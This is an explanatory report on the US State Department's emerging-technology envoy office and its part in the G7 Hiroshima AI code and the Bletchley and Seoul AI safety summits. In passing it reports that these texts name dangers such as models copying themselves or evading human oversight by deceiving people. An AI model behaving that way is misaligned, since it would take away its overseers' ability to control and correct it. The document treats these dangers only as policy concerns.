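# The State Department's Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology in Biden-era AI diplomacy

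## The office, its place in the State Department and its closure

The Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH) was a small office in the US State Department. It opened on 3 January 2023, under President Joe Biden, to coordinate diplomacy on artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology. The department dismissed the office's civil servants in July 2025, under President Donald Trump.

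During the Biden administration, the United States agreed to a code of conduct for AI developers with the other G7 members, took part in AI safety summits in Britain and South Korea, sponsored a resolution in the UN General Assembly and discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva. Official accounts of this work often credit "the United States" or the State Department without naming an office. Any estimate of S/TECH's share has to start from its authority and its staff, which was very small.

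### An envoy for emerging technology

The State Department does most of its work through bureaus. Some cover a region of the world, others a subject such as arms control or human rights, and most answer to one of several under secretaries. A special envoy works outside that structure. The president or the Secretary of State picks the envoy to lead diplomacy on one problem, usually one that several bureaus would otherwise share. A Secretary can create such a post quickly and keep it close to his own office, but an envoy has few staff and needs the bureaus' cooperation to get much done.

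In June 2019, the first Trump administration had told Congress of a different plan, a new bureau for cyberspace security and the security aspects of emerging technologies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected in 2020 that the State Department had not consulted the other agencies involved, and in January 2021 that it had not shown what data or evidence supported the proposal. *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), a GAO statement to a House subcommittee, covers this history.

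In July 2021 Antony Blinken, Biden's Secretary of State, told a conference that the administration wanted networks of technology partnerships with other democracies, and that he would build up the department's capacity for "cyber and tech diplomacy" (Peterson 2021, *Secretary of State Tony Blinken Sets Out Vision for Global Technology Diplomacy*). In October 2021 he announced two new bodies, the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP), which opened in April 2022, and the special envoy's office.

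FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech* quotes his reasons, which concerned both competition and rights. He argued that American diplomats should help write standards for new technologies that protect consumers, ease trade and respect people's rights. He also wanted them to push back against disinformation and the misuse of surveillance tools. He wanted to do this with democratic partners, "tech by tech, issue by issue".

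The office received a broad mandate in January 2023. The State Department's announcement, *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), described a centre of expertise that would develop and coordinate foreign policy on critical and emerging technologies and engage foreign partners on them. It listed biotechnology, advanced computing, AI and quantum information. The office was to work closely with the bureaus that already dealt with technology. IEEE-USA InSight pointed out at the time that the department had not specified how the office would relate to its existing Science and Technology Adviser.

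By March 2023, the State Department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* page included a mission statement for the office. S/TECH would be the department's "focal point" for strategic competition and allied cooperation on these technologies. It would lead the planning of technology diplomacy and help coordinate policy. Neither document gave S/TECH sole charge of any negotiation.

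GAO's two descriptions of S/TECH's role differ. *Cyber Diplomacy* (GAO, 2024) states that the office led foreign policy and diplomacy on critical and emerging technologies. A year later, Love-Grayer described a more modest role, in which the office led the development of strategy and coordinated the department's internal work. The later description is closer to the office's own mission statement.

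### Center, Remler and Fick

Seth Center, the deputy envoy, set up the office. According to Sunnylands' biographical page *Dr. Seth Center*, he had been a historian for the State Department and for the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy across agencies. He had also been the NSC's director for national security strategy and history. He then became a senior adviser to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, and led the writing of its final report. The commission convened the July 2021 conference where Blinken set out his plans. Center later worked on the department's Policy Planning Staff, where he helped draft its framework for cyberspace and emerging technology.

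The envoy's post was vacant when the office opened. Center was still deputy envoy at the end of May 2023, when he gave the keynote at *Science and Technology Diplomacy* (2023), a seminar of George Washington University's Space Policy Institute. At some later date he became acting special envoy, the title used in the Sunnylands biography. No permanent envoy is known to have been appointed. Under Center, Daniel Remler led the office's work on AI policy.

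Nathaniel Fick ranked above them as the first ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy. An ambassador-at-large covers a subject rather than a country, and this post required Senate confirmation. Fick had been a Marine Corps reconnaissance officer in Afghanistan and Iraq, then spent a decade building and running a cybersecurity software company. He held the post from September 2022 to January 2025.

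### The reporting line and the headcount

The "S" in S/TECH stands for the Secretary, and the office was formally part of the Secretary's own office, but in daily practice two officials stood between it and the Secretary. GAO reported that CDP and S/TECH both answered to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking official, but that S/TECH did so through CDP's ambassador. FedScoop had described the same chain when the office opened, with Center reporting to Fick and Fick to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman. In his *Statement for the Record* to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Fick (2023) named CDP and S/TECH as the two organisations he oversaw.

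Love-Grayer told Congress in April 2025 that S/TECH "reports directly to the Secretary", but did not explain why this differed from GAO's earlier account. Fick had left three months before, so the reporting line may have changed then. She may also have been describing the office's formal position in the department. For 2023 and 2024, when the AI negotiations took place, the evidence that the office reported through Fick is much stronger.

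S/TECH was much smaller than CDP. In fiscal 2022 the department gave CDP $18 million and 92 positions. Two of its policy units, one for cyberspace security and the other for communications networks and information policy, had 37 people each. By fiscal 2023 the bureau had 108 positions. Neither GAO account gives a comparable figure for S/TECH. In July 2025, during its last days, the office had five civil servants and an unknown number of Foreign Service officers, the career diplomats who rotate between postings. It may have been larger under Biden, and this count covers people rather than funded positions. Even so, S/TECH probably had to rely heavily on others to staff several simultaneous negotiations on three technologies.

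Fick thought the numbers were too low. After the November 2023 hearing, a senator asked him in writing whether the department needed more resources for AI. He replied that the two new bodies left it well placed, but that more personnel and money "remain a necessity". The exchange is in the hearing record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024).

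### Who did what on AI abroad

Several departments had to agree on a US position on AI before anyone negotiated it with foreign counterparts. The main legal text dividing this work among them was Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 11 dealt with US leadership abroad.

In that section, Biden told the Secretary of State to lead two efforts outside military and intelligence matters, in coordination with the president's national security, economic and science advisers. The first was to expand engagement with allies and partners so that they understood American AI policy and worked more closely with the United States. The second was to establish a strong international framework for managing AI's risks and harnessing its benefits, partly by encouraging other countries to support voluntary commitments like the safety pledges the White House had obtained from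 leading AI companies.

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to lead preparations for a joint effort on technical standards with allies and standards organisations, and to produce a plan for global engagement on AI standards within 270 days. He gave the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) the joint task of producing a playbook on AI in global development and an agenda for AI research worldwide.

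The order assigned these duties to the heads of departments, and Section 11 does not mention S/TECH. The order is therefore good evidence that the State Department had the diplomatic lead, but it does not show what part S/TECH played. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In practice the work was spread more widely still:

- **The NSC** ran the process through which agencies agreed on positions. The White House also took part in diplomacy directly. Fick (2024), in a second *Statement for the Record*, this one to a House subcommittee, described high-level dialogues on emerging technology with Singapore, South Korea and India, which the department had launched together with the White House and other agencies.
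- **Commerce** housed the US AI safety institute, which tested advanced models. Fick's team also worked with its assistant secretary, Thea Kendler, against irresponsible uses of technology by foreign governments.
- **USAID** led on the use of AI for global development.
- **The US Mission to the UN**, in New York, represented the United States in the General Assembly, where resolutions are negotiated.
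- **CDP** had the ambassador and the programme money. It planned to spend at least $7.5 million over five years on the responsible use and governance of AI abroad, including AI Connect, a programme that helps poorer countries to take part in international discussions of AI.
- **S/TECH** planned strategy on AI, quantum and biotechnology and worked on partnerships with other governments.

These responsibilities overlapped. For instance, CDP paid for a "Responsible AI Roadmap" for Southeast Asian policymakers, and USAID carried it out. Other parts of the State Department also worked on AI. The Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign disinformation, tested ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content. When Senator Robert Menendez asked Fick how anyone would inspect and enforce limits on AI in nuclear weapons, Fick replied that colleagues elsewhere in the department were responsible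 for that. Another official, Matthew Graviss, oversaw the department's own use of AI.

GAO had looked at this kind of arrangement in CDP's main field. State Department officials told the auditors that roles on cyber issues were "deliberately shared and complementary" across the department, so they constantly had to clarify them. When an issue involved several bureaus, officials decided case by case who would do what. GAO gave the example of internet freedom, which both CDP and the human rights bureau worked on. Officials, who were assessing their own system, thought this method was helping to prevent conflicts and breakdowns in communication.

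That finding concerns cyber issues, and it would be a stretch to apply it unchanged to AI. CDP officials did give GAO some limited evidence about AI, saying that their bureau and S/TECH overlapped in some areas, such as where AI policy met wider questions of internet governance. They said CDP handled the overarching cyber and digital topics, while S/TECH used international partnerships to advance work on emerging technology. Love-Grayer reported this to Congress without saying how the two settled the overlap.

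Fick was the department's most visible witness on AI, but his testimony is hard to use as evidence of S/TECH's own work. When he spoke of "my team" he meant both CDP and S/TECH, and he listed AI among the topics on which they worked "together". The fact that he attended a meeting or praised a text does not by itself show that S/TECH was responsible for it.

### The closure in 2025

Marco Rubio, Trump's Secretary of State, announced a reorganisation of the department in April 2025. The department then sent Congress a notice that it planned to eliminate S/TECH, the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation and the Science and Technology Adviser, and to have CDP absorb their functions, according to FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. FedScoop's reporter confirmed that the notice was authentic. CDP would move under the under secretary for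 economic growth.

A federal district court's order delayed the layoffs until the Supreme Court lifted it in July. On 11 July the department began to dismiss 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025). Three people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that all five of S/TECH's civil servants were among those dismissed. Some Foreign Service officers remained at S/TECH, unsure what would happen to them.

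The plan had been to move the work, and many of the staff had expected to move with it. *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) cites a former official who said that CDP had been about to take on AI specialists and quantum scientists with doctorates, but that the offices they were to come from had been largely eliminated. FedScoop reported that staff at the Office of Science and Technology Cooperation, who knew they were losing their jobs, had been handing over their work to colleagues in other units, some of whom also lost their jobs that Friday. These accounts come from unnamed officials, some of them newly dismissed, but three news outlets reported much the same thing.

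CDP could not make up the loss. It lost between nine and eleven people in the same round, by Cybersecurity Dive's count, and the department was breaking it up. Its cybersecurity division was moving to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, and the rest of CDP would report to an under secretary, one level lower than before.

The department gave the same reasons for all the offices it closed. A spokesperson said that many of them were outdated, had strayed from their original purpose, or "were simply duplicative". The spokesperson told FedScoop that the layoffs preserved core functions and that the department was keeping and reassigning essential staff. None of these remarks was specifically about S/TECH.

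S/TECH was perhaps duplicative to some extent. GAO had recorded its overlap with CDP, and Merry Walker, a Foreign Service officer who had worked at S/TECH, told FedScoop that she had seen the logic of a reorganisation because some science and technology functions were redundant. But she objected to the department laying off AI teams just as the White House was preparing an AI Action Plan that would very likely need diplomats to carry it out. The former official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW said such specialists could earn far more in the private sector, which suggests that the department would struggle to hire them back.

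Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, had a different complaint, about the break-up of CDP. He predicted that separate reporting chains for cyber and digital policy would produce "turf wars". The department's defence does not really address either complaint. Merging two overlapping offices can remove duplication, but that is a reason to move the specialists, not to dismiss most of them, as the department did.

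### AI diplomacy at the State Department in 2026

S/TECH's closest successor is CDP's Office of Emerging and Critical Technology Policy. An undated vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, which was online in April 2026, describes an office that formulates and coordinates foreign policy on AI, quantum, biotechnology and information technologies. The department was looking for an officer to handle incoming work on AI policy and to represent it with embassies and other agencies. The notice doesn't mention S/TECH, but the list of technologies is almost the same as S/TECH's, and the department had told Congress that S/TECH's functions would move to CDP, so this is a fairly safe inference.

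Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security, told senators in March 2026 that the Bureau of Emerging Threats now leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. DiNanno (2026) said in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that this work includes promoting American AI security as an international "gold standard" and penalizing adversaries who misuse AI. The bureau has five offices, including one for "disruptive technology", according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026). Different under secretaries therefore oversee AI policy and AI security, the kind of split Painter had warned about in cyber policy.

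Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, speaks for the department on AI more publicly than any other senior official. Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*, credited him with designing Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI. At an Atlantic Council event in June 2026, Helberg spoke about the limits of AI cooperation. The administration opposes working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks but is still talking to allies about a common response to some security threats, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Biden had ordered his Secretary of State to build an international framework for AI, and the officials who inherited S/TECH's subject now work under nearly the opposite instruction.

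In October 2026 the department told its staff to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. The old term remains in legal language and historical records.

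## The G7 code of conduct for AI developers, 2023

During S/TECH's first year, the United States negotiated a voluntary code of conduct in the G7 for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada), and the European Union also attends its meetings. Much of the code's wording came from promises that AI companies had made to the White House a few months earlier.

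### From Hiroshima to the September draft

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, during Japan's presidency of the group. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that they promised discussions that year on "responsible" use of generative AI, with a working group on issues including copyright and disinformation. These talks became the Hiroshima AI Process.

In July, President Biden announced that seven companies had made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out. The companies promised to:

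- test their models for dangerous abilities, with help from outside experts
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish their systems' abilities and limits
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
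- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2.

The White House also promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Three days after Biden's announcement, Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would do this through the Hiroshima process, using it to "expand and internationalise these commitments", but they did not mention S/TECH.

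On 7 September 2023 the G7's digital and technology ministers committed to developing a code and listed ten principles it might be based on. Eight of the ten correspond to the eight American commitments, and the one on publishing a model's "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" copies the American wording almost exactly. The other two concerned risk management policies and technical standards. The ministers left copyright and data protection for later.

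Five days after the ministers met, eight more companies joined the American pledges, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists twenty governments that the administration had consulted while developing the commitments, including those of all six other G7 countries. Some of these governments may have helped shape the American list before it reached the G7, although the White House did not explain what any of them contributed.

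### The October consultation

By mid-October the G7 ministers had agreed on a draft for consultation, the *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. It had an eleventh principle, on the data developers use to train their models. The European Commission opened a survey on the draft on 13 October.

The State and Commerce Departments jointly asked for comments under the heading *Commerce, State Gather Initial Public Input on G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Commerce's Patent and Trademark Office also took part, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation*.

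The G7 had little time to use the answers. Two of the American replies date from 24 October, six days before the leaders approved the final texts. Japan ran its own consultation from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, so the Japanese public could still comment on the draft after the leaders had approved the final texts.

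The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, wanted the G7 to stay closer to the White House commitments. Its *Feedback on the G7 International Draft Guiding Principles* (2023) asked for the same narrow scope and similar wording on content labelling. It also objected to the new Principle 11 because American courts were still hearing cases about whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, and SIIA did not want the G7 to prejudge them. It proposed replacing the passage with a statement that complying with existing copyright law is important.

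The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, wanted the opposite. Its Department for Professional Employees (DPE) speaks for twelve unions in the arts, entertainment and media, whose members often earn a share of later sales of their work. Members of five of those unions received more than $2.8 billion in such payments in 2021. DPE (2023) warned that without worldwide safeguards, developers would train AI on its members' work and then use the AI to replace them. It urged the government to keep the explicit language on copyright and the transparency of training data.

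The G7 changed Principle 11. The table compares the draft principle with the final version in the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and with the matching action in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

| | Draft Principles | Final Principles | Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
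| Heading | Data input "controls and audits" | Data input "measures", with protections for personal data and intellectual property | Same as the final Principles |
| Strength | Organisations "should commit" to safeguards | Organisations are "encouraged" to manage data quality | Organisations are "encouraged" to manage data quality and adopt safeguards |
| Copyright | Safeguards for copyrighted material, particularly before and during training | Intellectual property in the heading only | Safeguards to respect copyright, with no stage specified |
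| Openness about training data | "Should also be supported" | Same as the draft | Transparency is one of several optional measures |

Most of these changes favored SIIA. They removed the audits and the wording on safeguards before and during training, which was the wording most relevant to the court cases. The unions kept an explicit mention of copyright in the Code and the sentence on training data in the Principles, though both in weak form.

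The G7 also came close to what SIIA wanted on three other points. It limited the final texts to "the most advanced" systems, added "where technically feasible" to the principle on labelling, and wrote into the Code that incident reports should be shared in a way that protects intellectual property. But it did not adopt the White House definition of scope or refer to the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, both of which SIIA had requested.

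None of this proves that SIIA's letter caused the changes. Other companies and other G7 governments may have wanted the same things, and the American government had its own reasons not to take sides in pending lawsuits. The negotiators were clearly in a hurry, since the final Principles still included a promise to write a code of conduct, which the G7 issued the same day.

### What the Code took from the White House

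The G7 leaders welcomed both documents on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened in Britain. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on developers to commit to the Code. Its eleven actions have nearly the same headings as the Principles but much more detail, a good deal of which came from the White House.

The companies had promised "internal and external red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. The Code calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" at several points in a system's life, with red-teaming as one method. SIIA had argued that independent testing should not be the default for every advanced system, but the G7 kept independent testing in the Code, subject to a general rule that measures should match the risk.

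The clearest sign of borrowing is the list of dangers to test for. In both texts, the list begins with weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and models that copy themselves. Both add that cyber capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include". The G7 added nuclear risks, threats to democracy and human rights, and chain reactions that could harm a whole city.

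The G7 went further than the White House on incident reporting. The White House's July commitments covered sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, but not reporting incidents. The ministers' September list also left out incident reporting, which first appeared in the October draft. In the Code, the G7 asks developers to work towards "reporting of incidents" and to share relevant information with public authorities "as appropriate". The G7 did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, so developers have a great deal of discretion.

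**Content labelling.** The companies had promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or provenance data (a record of where content came from) for audio and visual content only. The Code covers all AI-generated content, including text, and encourages labels that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. But these measures apply only "where technically feasible", a condition the White House commitments did not include. Under both texts, provenance data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

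The Code covers more than the White House commitments but binds developers less, because it is "voluntary guidance" for any organisation that chooses to follow it, whereas the commitments were promises made by named companies. The Code's section on testing still refers to "organizations making these commitments", although no organisation had to sign the Code. This wording is probably left over from the company pledges.

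On the day the Code was released, Inflection AI praised it in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for building on the July commitments so that they would apply "not just in the US but globally". Inflection had signed those commitments and stood to gain if its competitors abroad faced the same expectations.

The G7 ministers completed the Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December 2023. It combined the Code with principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI, and a programme of joint projects. It also included a report on generative AI by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that researches policy and sets voluntary standards. The principles included a twelfth that was not in the Code, on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The ministers also planned to recruit more governments and develop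 tools to monitor whether organisations followed the Code.

### Who negotiated for the United States

The G7 texts do not name any negotiators. Blinken (2024), in *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development*, described a progression from the company commitments to the G7 code, then to later summits and a UN resolution, and broadly credited the G7 work to "the U.S." The request for comments came from the State and Commerce Departments. None of these sources mentions S/TECH.

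The best evidence of the office's role is Johns Hopkins SAIS's *Lessons in AI Diplomacy* (2026), a notice for a talk in April 2026. It says that Daniel Remler, who had run S/TECH's work on AI, "led negotiations" on several international documents, including the Code. Remler gave the talk with Seth Center, his former chief, so the organisers had good access to people who knew what had happened. But the notice was publicity written more than two years after the Code, and its details may well have come from the speakers. It calls Remler the State Department's former AI coordinator and does not name his office. Japan chaired the G7 process, so he presumably led for the American side, though possibly only for the State Department's part of the US delegation.

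Daniel Oates, another State Department official, also worked on the Code. CNAS's *Daniel Oates*, a biography of him as a 2024 fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says he "helped negotiate" it. At CDP, he led the team that dealt with the G7, the OECD and the UN, and he had co-led the department's AI policy coordination group since 2016, long before S/TECH existed. The biography is closer in time to the negotiation than the Johns Hopkins notice, and it makes a more modest claim. People rarely understate their role in such biographies, so there is little reason to doubt it.

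The two accounts are compatible. Remler could have led while Oates contributed his experience of the G7, and Nathaniel Fick oversaw both their offices. S/TECH therefore probably had a leading part, and CDP probably did some of the negotiating. Neither account shows who drafted any passage or what Commerce did, though Raimondo had put her name to the plan. Much of what the Americans brought to the negotiations was existing White House text.

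### Voluntary rules and the reporting framework

Critics most often complain that the Code is too general and isn't binding. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the Code's eleven principles "too vague" for developers to adopt or carry out as written. The passage on incident reporting is an example of this vagueness.

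The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group, objects instead that the commitments are voluntary, which more precise wording would not change. In a June 2025 appeal included in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, the group urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments do not give people the legal clarity they need to protect their rights. The group nonetheless called the process "critical progress".

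Although the Code is voluntary, CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* argued that companies could write it into contracts, courts could consult it when deciding liability for harm, and governments could build it into their laws. A journal version of that analysis, Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), still called for the G7 to add common definitions and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

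The G7's own response was to make developers' conduct more visible. In March 2024 its ministers tasked the OECD with developing monitoring tools. Twenty organisations tested a reporting framework that summer, and the OECD launched it in February 2025. Participating organisations publish reports on how they apply the Code's eleven actions. CAIDP quotes the ministers, who defended the framework in December 2025 by saying that it reinforces accountability and provides transparency "through voluntary actions by AI providers".

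Seventeen organisations published the first reports in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, seven Japanese companies and a preparatory school, but not Meta or Inflection, which had signed the White House commitments. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports. The reports make it easier to compare developers, which the Code alone did not. But developers write their own reports and can decline to do so, so the framework addresses the complaint about vagueness more than the demand for enforceable rules.

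Government support has continued to grow. Japan's Friends Group, made up of countries that back the process, had 66 members by March 2026, when the OECD was already piloting a second version of the reporting framework. An update followed in May, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. But when the G7 leaders met at Évian, France, in June, they did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A year earlier, in Canada, the leaders had drawn on it in their plan for AI adoption. At Évian they concentrated on child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about AI incidents, a subject the Code had covered since 2023.

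## The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the network of AI safety institutes

Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Unlike the G7 talks, it included China. Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024.

At both summits, governments issued declarations, and companies made separate promises about how they would develop and test their models. None of these texts is legally binding. Most concern "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

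| Text | Governments | Companies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Joined |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, 2 November 2023 | Ten countries and the EU | Ten, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately | Not included |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex, 21 May 2024 | The same ten countries and the EU | None | Not included |
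| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | Announced by Britain and South Korea | 16 at first | One Chinese company, Zhipu |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | None | Not included |

### The agreements at Bletchley

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments agreed that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or because it does not behave as its makers intended. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and develop policies to address them, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They also said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not ask them to hand over their models.

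A smaller group discussed testing the next day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators test the frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where it was safe. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Both documents are the British chair's account of what others agreed, and the wording is loose. For example, governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances".

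The chair's summary also lists stronger ideas that participants put off to later summits. Some suggested turning the voluntary commitments into law, or presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. Another proposal was for governments to start testing models during training. But all the countries welcomed a British plan for a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

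### The American delegation at Bletchley

Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and her part is the best documented because reporters travelled with her. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, described two sessions, both largely closed to the press. Leaders attended the first, and company executives and civil society groups joined them for the second. A White House official told the reporters that Harris would urge governments to manage the "full spectrum" of AI risks, including discrimination by lenders and landlords who use AI. This agenda was broader than Britain's, which focused on frontier AI. Harris said afterwards that her message had been well received.

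Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made the main American announcement at Bletchley. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), she said that the United States would create an AI safety institute inside NIST, part of her department, and that it would form a partnership with Britain's new institute. The two governments signed the partnership agreement in 2024. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, she called it "the culmination" of her promise at Bletchley.

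The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists the same institute among other initiatives. Only one item explicitly gave the State Department a task, which was to work with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries, on a pledge about governments' own use of AI.

Fick told senators two weeks later that he had attended the summit, but did not say what he did there. Harris's national security adviser, Phil Gordon, was on her flight home. No known account places anyone from the NSC staff or S/TECH at Bletchley, but accounts of summits often leave out supporting staff, so some may have been there.

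### Seoul: severe risks and company thresholds

The leaders who met online on 21 May represented the ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), they named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety and promised to help put the G7 Code into practice. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), contains their "shared ambition" to develop an international network for research on AI safety. The leaders listed possible joint work, such as sharing information about models and building joint tests, but did not commit to any of it.

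The next day, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific, describing two kinds of ability that could make a model severely dangerous. A model might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

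Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not joined the declaration, did join the statement. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists China among the participating governments, so China took part in the summit without joining the statement.

The companies made the most concrete promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. But the companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate".

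The text also repeats all eight commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023, some almost word for word. This extended the American list to companies based in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### The Americans at Seoul and Remler's part

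Much less is known about the American delegation at Seoul. The British list of participants names only governments and organisations. Raimondo published a strategy on AI safety as the summit began and announced plans for a global network of safety institutes, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. These announcements do not establish whether she travelled to Seoul.

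A week before the Seoul summit, Seth Center, who ran S/TECH, co-led the American delegation to AI talks with China in Geneva, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). That spring he also joined White House and Commerce officials at the first meeting of an AI working group with South Korea, the summit's co-host, as BABL AI's *South Korea and U.S. Establish Bilateral AI Working Group* reported. Neither meeting was part of the summit, and no known source shows that he attended it.

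The only evidence for S/TECH's part in the summit texts is the notice from Johns Hopkins SAIS, which credits Daniel Remler with leading negotiations on "the AI Summit Communiques" without specifying which summits. The texts do not name any negotiators, and no official or independent confirmation is known. CNAS employs Remler, and its *AI Diplomacy* (2026), which promotes an interview with him, calls him a "bona fide AI diplomat" but does not mention any document he worked on.

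The claim is plausible given Remler's job, but it has less support than the similar claim about the G7 Code, where Daniel Oates's biography at least confirms that the State Department took part. In both cases, Remler would have led at most the American side.

### How State and Commerce built the network

The network of safety institutes shows more clearly how the two departments divided their work. After Raimondo's announcement in May, she and Blinken announced that their departments would host the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The list omits Germany and Italy, which had endorsed the idea in Seoul, and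 includes Kenya, which had not been part of the leaders' declaration.

The U.S. Department of Commerce did the technical work. Its AI safety institute chaired the network and, with its British and Singaporean counterparts, led a first joint test. The testers examined the general academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, its abilities in several languages and its tendency to make things up. According to a Commerce fact sheet, small differences in method could affect the results, which matters because countries can rely on each other's tests only if the results are comparable.

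The members also agreed on six qualities that a risk assessment should have, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content. USAID provided the US government's share of $3.8 million, which also covered broader AI work in the countries where the agency operated.

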